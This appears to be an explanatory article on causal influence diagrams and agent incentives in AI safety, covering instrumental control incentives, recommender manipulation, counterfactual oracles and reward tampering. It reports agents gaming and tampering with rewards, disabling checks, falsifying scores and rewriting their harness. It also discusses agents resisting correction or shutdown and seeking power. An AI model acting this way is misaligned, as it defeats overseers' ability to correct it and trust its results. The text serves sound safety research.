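# Causal influence diagrams and the agent with no incentive to affect the outside world

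## Agents, rewards and causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the agent's choices, the quantities it tries to maximise and other relevant parts of its environment, and its arrows run from causes to effects. AI safety researchers use CIDs to work out which parts of the world an agent would gain by changing. An agent rewarded for one job may be able to earn more reward by interfering with something its designers never meant it to touch. That opportunity appears on the diagram as a chain of arrows from the agent's decision, through the thing it could interfere with, to the reward. If designers break the chain, the agent loses its incentive to interfere, even if it is still able to.

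### An assistant in an office

Many of these agents come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from feedback to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent takes an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. A number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing.

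Suppose a company puts a software assistant in one of its offices to work for a manager. The manager types a request, perhaps for a summary of last month's sales, and that text is the assistant's observation. The assistant's action is whatever text it sends out in response. The reward is a rating between 0 and 1, which the manager types in after reading the result. The assistant's policy is the rule that takes everything it has seen so far and yields its next action, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is a fixed stretch of steps after which the rewards for that stretch are final; here, one working day. (Usage varies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) an episode can also end with an event, such as a robot falling over, and some tasks, such as traffic control, may have no natural end.)

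The assistant may also have a world model, its own account of how observations and rewards depend on its actions. The assistant might use it to predict that a one-page summary will get a reward of 0.8 and a ten-page one 0.3. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the model as optional, because "model-free" methods find good policies by trial and error alone.

The assistant also has an e-mail account, so it can reach people the manager never sees, such as head office staff, customers and suppliers. They are part of the outside world, which is everything beyond the room or channel where the task and its reward take place.

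In Murphy's formulation the agent's goal is to choose the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards,

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward function, and the expectation averages over everything that could happen under $\pi$. The sum contains ratings and nothing else. What the manager wanted from the summary counts only so far as it moves the ratings.

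*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) divides reinforcement learning into three jobs for the designer: construct a reward that reflects satisfaction with the agent, build an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. The third job is the hard one, and it gets harder as the agent gets better at finding other ways to earn reward.

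Some invented numbers illustrate how it fails. If the assistant spends the day on the summary, it produces a good one with probability 0.8. The manager is attentive with probability 0.9, and an attentive manager gives a good summary a rating of 1. Otherwise the rating is 0, so the expected rating for honest work is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But head office sets the rules for ratings, and a sufficiently persuasive e-mail would, with probability 0.95, lead it to order immediate full marks for all software assistants. Writing that e-mail takes all day and leaves no time for the summary, but the expected rating is 0.95. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore writes the e-mail, even if it has no ill will towards the company and no interest in head office for its own sake.

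### Why control is useful for so many goals

The office is a special case of an older argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue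 them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. The step from the first claim to the second needs its own argument. Money would help most people get most of what they want, yet few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they care about other things as well. Thorstad concludes that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not support its strongest form, in which agents pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

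The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 test tasks to successive versions of one open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and counted the answers that contained reasoning such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. The share was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The 46.1% figure is doubtful because the two models that graded the answers agreed on only 55% of them at that point. The test also covers only what a model writes in response to a scenario, which may differ from what it would do with a real e-mail account.

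CID analysis can leave the general thesis unsettled because it addresses the narrower question of whether influencing a particular variable would raise a given agent's reward in given surroundings. In the office example, influencing the rules at head office would raise the reward, and this would still be true if most other agents in most other places had no use for power.

### Causal graphs and interventions

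A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm influences whether the security company calls. "Burglar" and "earthquake" are the parents of "alarm". A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way along the chain, such as burglar → alarm → call. A variable's descendants are all the variables it has a directed path to, and its ancestors are all the variables that have a directed path to it.

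The graph must be acyclic, which means no directed path may return to its starting point. Real situations contain feedback; for example, today's rating may shape tomorrow's request. Modelers usually handle this by giving each variable a separate node for each time step, so that the arrows always run forward in time.

Arrows record who influences whom. To say how, each variable needs a structural function, a rule that computes its value from the values of its parents plus a random input of its own:

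$$v = f^V(\mathrm{pa}^V, \varepsilon^V).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^V$ stands for the parents' values and $\varepsilon^V$ for the random input, which represents whatever the model leaves out. In the office, the rating is 1 if head office's order is in force, or if the summary is good and the manager is attentive. Otherwise it is 0. The manager's attentiveness is the random input. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this form, in which all the randomness comes from independent random inputs and the functions are deterministic, so the values of the random inputs determine everything else.

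An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the structural function of X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, this removes all the arrows into X, so the intervention may change X's descendants but not its ancestors. For example, setting off the alarm by hand may prompt a call from the security company, but it does not cause a burglary. In the office example, do(order = none) keeps the rules at head office fixed no matter what anyone writes to head office. The expected rating for the persuasive e-mail then drops from 0.95 to 0, while the rating for honest work stays at 0.72, so the assistant is better off writing the summary. Everitt and colleagues write $W_x$ for the value that a variable W takes under do(X = x).

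Intervening on a variable differs from observing its value, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic with two treatments, here called A and B. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on B recover if it is below, say, 0.3. If the clinic gave everyone A, 40% would recover, against 30% for B. But the doctors give A to patients aged 0.8 and over, and B to the rest. In the records, nobody on A recovers, while 37.5% of those on B do. B therefore looks better in the records, though A is the better treatment, because age influences both treatment and recovery. The intervention do(treatment = A) removes the arrow from age to treatment and gives the correct 40%. An agent choosing between actions needs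 to know the effect of intervening, and so does anyone asking what the agent could gain by an action.

### Adding decisions and utilities

A CID is a causal graph with three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent what the agent tries to maximise, which in reinforcement learning is the rewards. All other variables are chance nodes, also called structure nodes, and are usually drawn as circles.

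A decision node has no structural function until the agent supplies one, which is its policy. Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent knows when it chooses. The policy can use only this information. Once the policy is in place, the CID becomes an ordinary causal model in which every variable has a probability distribution. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities. A decision node can represent a single act or the choice of a whole policy for a long task, and Everitt and colleagues use the second option to fit many-step problems into diagrams with one decision.

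The office diagram has one decision node, for the text the assistant sends out that day, and one utility node, for the rating. There are four chance nodes: the manager's request, the quality of the summary, the order from head office, and the workload of the clerk who reads head office's mail. The arrows are these:

- request → decision, an information link, since the assistant reads the request before it acts
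- request → summary quality, and decision → summary quality
- decision → order from head office
- summary quality → rating, and order from head office → rating
- decision → clerk's workload

An agent's decision can affect its reward through any directed path from the decision to a utility node. The office example has two such paths. The company intended the one that runs through the quality of the summary, but another runs through the order from head office. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it has a reason to influence that variable because doing so changes the agent's utility. It can have this incentive only on variables along such a path.

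Long e-mails to head office increase the clerk's workload, but no arrow leads from the workload to the rating, so the assistant gains nothing by making the clerk busy. Any change in the workload is a side effect. The request affects the rating, but it comes before the decision, so the assistant cannot change it.

The diagram doesn't include the probabilities from the worked example, so it would also fit a company whose head office ignored ninety-nine e-mails out of a hundred. Everitt and colleagues count this as both a strength and a weakness, because an analyst can draw firm conclusions without knowing any quantities but cannot tell a strong incentive from a weak one. The analyst also has to get the arrows right. If one is left out, the analysis misses a route, and nothing in the diagram shows the omission.

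Influence diagrams and causal models both predate their use in AI safety. Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people make better decisions, and the arrows in those diagrams did not always stand for causes. Pearl's work on causal models gave a precise meaning to the arrows and to interventions, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid of influence diagrams and causal models. From 2019, Everitt and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, instead used the diagrams to help designers predict what a trained system would try to do. Researchers are still extending the formalism. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adds explicit limits on what an agent may choose and a way to assemble large models from smaller ones.

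### The world, the world model and the planning model

So far the office diagram has described how things really are, but the assistant chooses based on its beliefs, which may be wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) therefore use two CIDs, one for the true structure of the environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. For convenience, they assume that both contain the same variables, though a real agent might describe its surroundings with quite different variables from those its builders use.

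Mistaken beliefs change what an agent does. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) recounts a model by Schumacher and Thysen in which a worker decides whether to make cold calls. The calls also damage a reputation, but the worker's causal diagram omits this effect, so the worker overestimates the value of calling. In the office example, if the assistant wrongly believes that a filter blocks all mail to head office, it sees no point in writing, even though writing could lead to reward. If it wrongly believes that head office pays attention to its mail, it may send many useless appeals that the clerk will have to read.

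An agent's beliefs also don't determine whether it has an incentive to affect the outside world, because it may not use all of them when it plans. Cohen and colleagues design an agent, BoMAI, that works in a sealed room and acts to maximize only the current episode's reward. It holds many candidate world models, each with a probability. At the start of an episode it picks the most probable one and, unless it is exploring, acts as if that model were true. If the office assistant worked this way, it might give 40% to a model in which head office ignores e-mail, and 30% to each of two models in which head office reads it, which differ in how head office responds. The assistant would then plan as if nobody will read the e-mail, even though it assigns a 60% probability to someone reading it.

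An agent's planning model is the model it uses to evaluate its actions. In BoMAI, this model differs from the agent's full beliefs because the agent discards all but one candidate model. Designers can also make the two differ on purpose. They could let the assistant learn that e-mails change the rules at head office, but have it score its options in a model where the rules never change. The assistant could then answer questions about the effects of its e-mails accurately, but would see no advantage in sending one.

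The assistant's planning model governs only its choices. If it e-mails head office for a reason other than changing the rules, such as to ask for the sales figures, the e-mail still reaches the real head office, where it adds to the clerk's work and may change the rules. A model-free assistant has no planning model for anyone to alter. Trial and error strengthens whichever actions brought high ratings, so if a message to head office leads to a high rating even once during training, the assistant can learn to send more of them without representing why they work.

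## How a diagram shows what an agent has reason to control

An action usually affects an agent's reward in several ways. To tell whether the agent has reason to control one variable, an analyst must separate the effect that passes through that variable from the action's other effects. The exact definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI) does this with a thought experiment in which that variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the rest of the world responds to the actual decision.

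### A recommender with two kinds of post

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a program that selects posts for a social media user to get as many clicks as possible. The example takes up computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that such a program would change its users to make their clicks easier to predict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can show calm posts or inflammatory ones. Apart from any effect on the user's opinions, calm posts get 5 clicks and inflammatory posts get 3. A user with inflamed opinions clicks 4 more times, whichever posts are shown. The user starts out calm, and only inflammatory posts change that.

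| Clicks | Opinion stays calm | Opinion becomes inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 9 |
| Inflaming posts | 3 | 7 |

Only two of the four entries can occur in practice. Calm posts leave the user calm and get 5 clicks, and inflaming posts inflame the user and get 7, so the program shows inflaming posts. The diagram has arrows from posts to clicks, from posts to opinion and from opinion to clicks.

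If the program shows inflammatory posts but the user's opinion is what it would have been under calm ones, the clicks fall from 7 to 3. Because the number of clicks changes, the program has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's opinion.

### The definition

The figure of 3 clicks comes from a nested counterfactual, which is a hypothetical case inside another hypothetical case. For a variable $X$ and an alternative decision $d$, the nested counterfactual is the agent's total utility if $X$ alone responded as though the decision had been $d$. Its symbol is $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, and an analyst with a full causal model can compute it as follows:

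1. Draw a value for every random input in the model.
2. Set the decision to $d$, run the model, and keep only the resulting value of $X$. This value is $X_d$.
3. Run the model again with the same random inputs and the agent's own policy, but force $X$ to take the value $X_d$.
4. Add up the utilities.

The second run uses the same random inputs as the first, so any change in the total comes from how $X$ responds to the decision.

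Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, compares this quantity with the utility the agent actually expects. Let $\mathrm{pa}^D$ stand for what the agent observes before it chooses. The agent has an ICI on $X$, given those observations, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\right]$$

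for some alternative decision $d$. The 2021 definition leaves the words "for some alternative decision" implicit, but Carey and colleagues state them outright in their earlier version. They also point out that statisticians who study mediation already had a name for the difference between the two sides, the natural indirect effect. It is the part of a treatment's effect that passes through one intermediate variable. The condition on every optimal policy excludes incentives that would depend on how the agent happens to break a tie.

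Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the same test without nested counterfactuals. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through $X$, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an ICI on $X$. In the recommender example, the first copy would choose the posts that shape the user's opinion, and the second the posts the user can click on. With the second copy fixed at "inflaming", switching the first from "inflaming" to "calm" reduces the number of clicks by 4.

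The definition requires a difference in utility, but not necessarily a gain. If inflamed users clicked less than calm ones, the program would show calm posts. It would still have an ICI on opinion, in this case a reason to keep the user calm.

An ICI also doesn't have to change what the agent does. If an inflamed opinion added only half a click, inflaming posts would get 3.5 clicks and calm ones 5, so the program would show calm posts. But if the posts stayed calm and only opinion responded as though they were inflaming, the total would be 5.5. This differs from 5, so there is an ICI on opinion even though the program doesn't inflame it.

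A related behavioural test, which the working group's post credits to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, is whether the agent would choose differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. With the original bonus of 4 clicks, the program would choose differently, because once opinion is fixed, calm posts get 2 more clicks than inflaming ones whether the user is calm or inflamed. With a bonus of half a click, its choice would not change, since it would show calm posts anyway. The two tests can therefore give different results for a particular model, though both lead to the same condition on the graph.

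### The path test and its proof

Computing a nested counterfactual takes a complete model, with every function and probability filled in. Designers seldom have one. Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* gives a test that needs only the arrows:

*A CID with a single decision $D$ admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ to a utility node that passes through $X$.*

"Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. $X$ may also be at the end of the path, since an agent trivially has reason to control its own utility.

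The "only if" half of the theorem makes the test sound, meaning that there is no incentive when the path is missing. Suppose no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Then either $D$ has no path to $X$, or $X$ has no path to any utility node. If both paths existed, joining them at $X$ would produce the path we assumed was missing, since the graph has no cycles.

In the first case, $D$ has no path to $X$. Changing the decision to $d$ leaves $X$ at its original value, which means $X_d = X$. Forcing $X$ to take that value changes nothing, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$. The manager's request in the office example is such an $X$, because it comes before the assistant's decision.

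In the other case, $X$ has no path to a utility node. The decision may well change $X$, but forcing $X$ to any value leaves every utility unchanged, so again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$. The workload of the clerk at head office is an example.

In both cases the equality holds for every setting of the random inputs, so the two expectations are equal. The argument doesn't depend on any probabilities or on the agent's policy being good, so it rules out an ICI on $X$ in every model that fits the graph.

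The "if" half makes the test complete, because whenever the path exists, some model with that graph contains the incentive. The proof builds one. Label the nodes on the path $D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$, with $X$ among them. Let every variable be 0 or 1. Each node on the path after $D$ copies the node before it, and all variables off the path stay at 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Let $X$ respond as though the decision had been 0. Then $X$ becomes 0, the nodes after it copy the 0 down to $U$, and the utility falls from 1 to 0, so the agent has an ICI on $X$.

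### Paying for predicted clicks

In the diagram, the recommender's path to more clicks has two arrows, one from the posts to the user's opinion and one from opinion to clicks. Carey and colleagues see little that a designer can do about the first arrow, so they remove the second by changing the objective. Instead of rewarding the program for real clicks, the company rewards it for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinion.

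For a user who began calm, the model predicts 5 clicks for calm posts and 3 for inflammatory ones, so the program now shows calm posts. The posts can still influence the user's opinion, but no arrow leads from the new opinion to the reward, so the program gains nothing by changing it. The original opinion does affect the reward, but the program can't change it because it comes before the decision. The redesign reduces the company's real clicks from 7 to 5.

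The redesign works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changing the user's mind. If the company fits its model to ordinary records, in which users who saw inflaming posts clicked 7 times, the model will predict 7 clicks for inflaming posts, and the program will go back to showing them. An analyst who looked only at the diagram would miss the problem, because the model still computes its prediction from the posts and the original opinion. Carey and colleagues suggest using either a model that treats posts as independent of one another or one fitted to data from users who each saw a single post. They also caution more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. In the badly fitted model, the high prediction for inflaming posts is a proxy for the inflamed opinion.

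The company also has to keep the model frozen. If it refits the model each month to users' current opinions, and the program maximises its reward over a year, the route from posts to reward through opinion returns, because this month's posts shape opinions, which shape next month's predictions, which determine the reward. But a model that the company never refits goes out of date, and a user who takes up gardening for reasons unrelated to the program will keep seeing posts chosen for last year's interests.

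### What an agent would control if it could

An older concept, the value of control, drops the requirement that the agent be able to reach the variable. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues cites a definition by Shachter and Heckerman, in which the value of control is the most that a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. It is positive when

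$$\max_{\pi,\, c^X} V^{\pi, c^X} > \max_{\pi} V^{\pi},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$, and $c^X$ is a new rule, chosen by the wizard, for how $X$ depends on its parents. In the recommender with its original objective, the wizard would inflame the user while the program showed calm posts. That combination gets 9 clicks, so the wizard's help is worth 2.

The working group's post illustrates the difference with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would value control over the weather, which affects how green the grass gets, but he has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it because his sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. He does have an ICI on the grass.

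In the graphical test for value of control, the analyst first deletes any information link that the agent has no use for, then checks only for a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Mr Jones sees whether the newspaper has arrived before he decides about the lawn, but the newspaper has no bearing on the grass, so the analyst deletes its link, and control over the newspaper has no value. The link from the weather forecast stays. Mr Jones would value a wizard who made the forecast more accurate, but not one who forced it to read "rain" every day.

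Any variable that passes the path test for an ICI also passes the test for value of control, because the second half of its path leads from the variable to a utility node. Within a particular model, though, an agent can have an ICI on a variable that has no value of control. If calm and inflaming posts both got 3 clicks on their own merits, the program would show inflaming posts, get 7 clicks and have an ICI on opinion. The wizard couldn't increase the clicks by changing opinion, because the inflaming posts would already produce the opinion that gets the most clicks.

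Everitt and colleagues distinguish between having reason to influence something and being able to influence it. They apply this distinction to a system that answers questions and earns reward for correct answers. Suppose someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. If it predicts bankruptcy and people trust the prediction, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. In the diagram, the state of the world lies on a path from the answer to the reward, so the system has reason to give self-fulfilling answers. Stuart Armstrong's proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a biased coin for each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

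The coin toss always breaks the path from the system's answer, through the world, to its reward. On heads, the answer influences the world, but the world has no effect on the reward. The world does affect the reward on tails, but then the answer doesn't influence the world. The system therefore never has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the state of the world, although on tails it would still value control over that state.

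That remaining value matters if the diagram is wrong. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. A diagram drawn from the game's rules would leave out the arrow from the player's buttons to the code that keeps score. The path test for an ICI would then miss the score-keeping code, but the test for value of control would include it, because the code affects the score whether or not the player can reach it. A designer who suspects that the diagram is missing arrows can use the second test to get a longer list of things to protect.

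### Three names since 2019

The literature has used three names for these concepts, and a term may have different meanings in older and newer papers. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with a positive value of control. They rejected the name "control incentive", arguing that it should apply only to variables that the agent can influence within the model, whereas "intervention" suggests a change from outside.

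Carey and colleagues, whose group overlapped with the first, objected a few months later that intervention incentives overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to cause it. They reused the rejected name, "control incentive", for a new concept limited to variables on a path from the decision to utility. The 2021 paper renamed it the instrumental control incentive.

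*MONA* (2025), which proposes a way of training AI systems to optimise only their near-term reward, still uses the shorter name "control incentive" in its own theorem, though it restates Theorem 18 under the full name, "instrumental control incentive" (ICI). Carey and colleagues list Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's paper on the boxed agent BoMAI among the analyses that used the 2019 criteria. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) keeps the ICI and adds a broader "impact incentive", which also covers an agent's side effects.

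### What the graph cannot settle

Theorem 18 rules out the incentive in every model whose graph lacks the path. If the graph has the path, the theorem shows only that some model with that graph contains the incentive, and the real situation may be a different one. For example, suppose inflamed users click 4 more times because they are angry, and 4 fewer times because they log off earlier. Every arrow represents a real effect, but the two effects on clicks cancel, so the program has no ICI on opinion.

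Exact cancellation should be rare. Everitt and colleagues cite Meek's result that two variables that a graph leaves connected are statistically dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives.

A more common problem is that the graph has no quantities. In the recommender, the program will inflame users only if an inflamed opinion is worth more than 2 extra clicks. The diagram is the same whether the bonus is 4 clicks, which leads the program to inflame its users, or half a click, which doesn't. A designer who tried to remove every path would put as much effort into the second case as the first. The working group's post leaves open how to quantify an agent's degree of influence. For settings with several agents, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives methods for changing a system's incentives to meet quantitative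 as well as qualitative requirements, but the calculations take a lot of computation and the paper tries them only on small teaching examples.

When the causal structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues suggest drawing several plausible diagrams and repeating the test on each, which takes little work. Diagrams are poorly suited to situations in which one event determines how the others are connected. If a recommender's first choice determines whether the user ever opens the app again, a decision tree, which has a separate branch for each outcome, represents this more naturally.

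Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent is perfectly rational and that it reasons about causes. They concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. A weak agent may miss a route that the diagram shows, so an ICI is better evidence of what a very capable agent would do than of what a weak one would do. Agents that don't reason causally might need a different theory of incentives.

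Theorem 18 covers one decision, but a real recommender makes thousands. An analyst can study one of them by assuming a fixed policy for the others, which turns them into ordinary variables. The result then depends on that policy. For example, an agent might earn a reward for opening a lock with two dials, which it sets one after the other. If the analyst assumes that the agent will set the second dial correctly, the agent has an ICI on the first. If the assumed setting is wrong, nothing the agent does with the first dial can open the lock, and the ICI disappears from the model, though the path remains in the graph.

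Treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision avoids this dependence, but it works only with a single agent. As the working group notes in its post, the analyst also can't say which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to. A complete test for several decisions exists for a related concept, value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) shows how to tell from a graph whether observing a variable before choosing could help an agent, provided that the agent remembers enough of its past. The paper leaves ICIs to future work.

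Holding policies fixed is especially misleading when another part of the system learns. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor picks actions and a critic scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to predict the real reward. An action affects the state of the world and the real reward, but the actor's utility depends only on the action and the critic's scores. With the critic fixed, no path runs from the action through the state to the actor's utility, so the test finds no ICI on the state. The working group warns in its post that the actor will still behave as if it had an ICI on the state, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states. The group says the single-decision test should be used only when no other part of the system adapts to the change the analyst imagines.

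## The routes by which an agent can reach its own reward

Some routes to reward take several steps. An agent could spend its first hour changing how a computer calculates its reward, then collect inflated rewards for the rest of the year. A diagram with a single decision shows all of this as one arrow. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the steps separately, then look for changes to the agent's objective that break each unwanted route.

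In reward tampering, an agent raises its reward by changing the calculation behind it, or the inputs to that calculation, instead of doing the task. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward but leaves the calculation alone. A cleaning robot rewarded for a clear floor would be gaming its reward if it pushed rubbish under a rug, and tampering with it if it rewrote the program that counts the rubbish.

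*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites research in which working AI agents tampered by disabling checks in a program, leaking the correct labels or falsifying intermediate scores. Some agents also rewrite their own harness, the code that runs and tests the underlying model. Later versions inherit these changes, so tampering can accumulate.

### Rocks, diamonds and a rewritable reward

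Everitt and Hutter use a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves and pushes objects. At each step, the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The diagram has a state $S_t$, an action $A_t$ and a reward $R_t$ for each step $t$. Each state and action has an arrow to the next state, and each state also has an arrow to the reward for that step. Three steps are enough to show the pattern, which repeats in longer tasks.

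In this diagram the agent can reach reward only through the state of the board. But a real reward usually comes from a program on a computer that the agent might be able to reach. The gridworld represents the program by two special squares, which hold the two $\Theta$ values in the formula

$$R_t = \Theta_t^{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_t^{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

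The values start at 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and each changes sign whenever the agent steps on its square. Suppose the board has one diamond and three rocks, and all four fit in the goal area. An honest agent can earn at most 1 per step. An agent that steps on the rock square once and then brings all four objects into the goal area earns 4 per step, 3 of which come from rocks the user wanted kept out.

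The full diagram needs a few more nodes. $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$. $D_t$ is feedback from people, used in designs where feedback trains the reward function. $O_t$ is the image from the agent's camera, used in designs that calculate reward from the image, and $L_t$ is the condition of the camera's lens.

| Route | Arrows | Use in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Task state | $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ | Push the diamond into the goal area |
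| Reward function | $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ | Step on the rock square, so that rocks earn 1 |
| Feedback | $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ | Visit someone who approves of everything |
| Observations | $A_1 \to L_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Cover the lens with a picture of diamonds |

Designers want to keep the route through the task state, because without it the agent would have no reason to do the task. Reward gaming also uses this route, so removing the other three routes does nothing to prevent it.

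When an agent makes several decisions, the path test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) needs a refinement. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent gains from influencing that variable only if it learns something useful by doing so, as when it wipes a dirty lens to see where the diamond is. Everitt and Hutter count this as an incentive for information and use "tampering" only for incentives to control.

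Designers could try to block the unwanted routes by isolating or encrypting the reward program. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such defences will keep working as agents become more capable, so they change what the agent maximises.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

In current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, the agent evaluates every plan with the reward function in force at the moment of choice. At step $t$ it does the following:

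1. Read today's reward function, $\Theta_t$.
2. For each possible policy, simulate the states that would follow.
3. Score all of those states with $\Theta_t$, even where the plan would have changed the reward function by then.
4. Take the first action of the policy with the highest total, $\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k; \Theta_t)$, where $m$ is the last step.

Now the plan to flip the rock square and bring in everything scores 1 − 3 = −2 per step, while the honest plan scores 1. In the diagram, an arrow $\Theta_1 \to R_2$ replaces the arrow $\Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent would still benefit if $\Theta_1$ were different, but it can't change $\Theta_1$ because $\Theta_1$ comes before its first action.

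Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, compared an ordinary agent with a current-reward-function agent on a board with more rocks than diamonds. Each agent could push a word that determined which of the two objects earned reward. The ordinary agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-reward-function agent was model-free. It learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and followed whichever one the word currently selected. It did not push the word, and it earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

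The method assumes that the agent can compute what the current reward function would assign to any state, including states it has never visited. Many agents instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, which brings back the incentive to tamper. After stepping on the rock square by accident a few times, such an agent will correctly predict that tampering increases its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the problem is more fundamental, because an agent that must infer what its rewards stand for may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its users, and no observation can refute this.

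The reward function may still change for other reasons, so tomorrow's action may serve a different goal from today's. Designers must decide whether the agent should account for this when it plans.

An agent that takes into account possible changes to its reward function reasons backwards from the final step, working out what it would do under each reward function it might then have. This creates a new path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. The path passes through the agent's own later action, but that action may serve a different reward function, so Everitt and Hutter treat it like the action of a separate agent and count the path as an incentive to control the reward function. For example, the user may decide that rocks are welcome after all and try to update the reward function. The updated agent would bring in all three rocks, which is worth −2 per step under the current function,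 so the current agent has reason to stop the user. Omohundro had predicted that agents would protect their goals in this way. The same incentive protects the reward function against accidents and vandals, but it also makes the agent resist correction.

Alternatively, an agent can plan as though all its future actions will serve its current reward function, even if that function changes. In its planning model, no path runs from $\Theta_2$ to the reward, so it has no reason to prevent an update, but also no reason to protect the reward function. If the shortest way to the diamond crosses the rock square, the agent will take it and then spend the rest of the episode collecting rocks.

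Optimizing the current reward function also does not preserve the user's ability to correct the agent. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that earns reward for diamonds and can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may be able to predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later change the reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function favours more diamonds.

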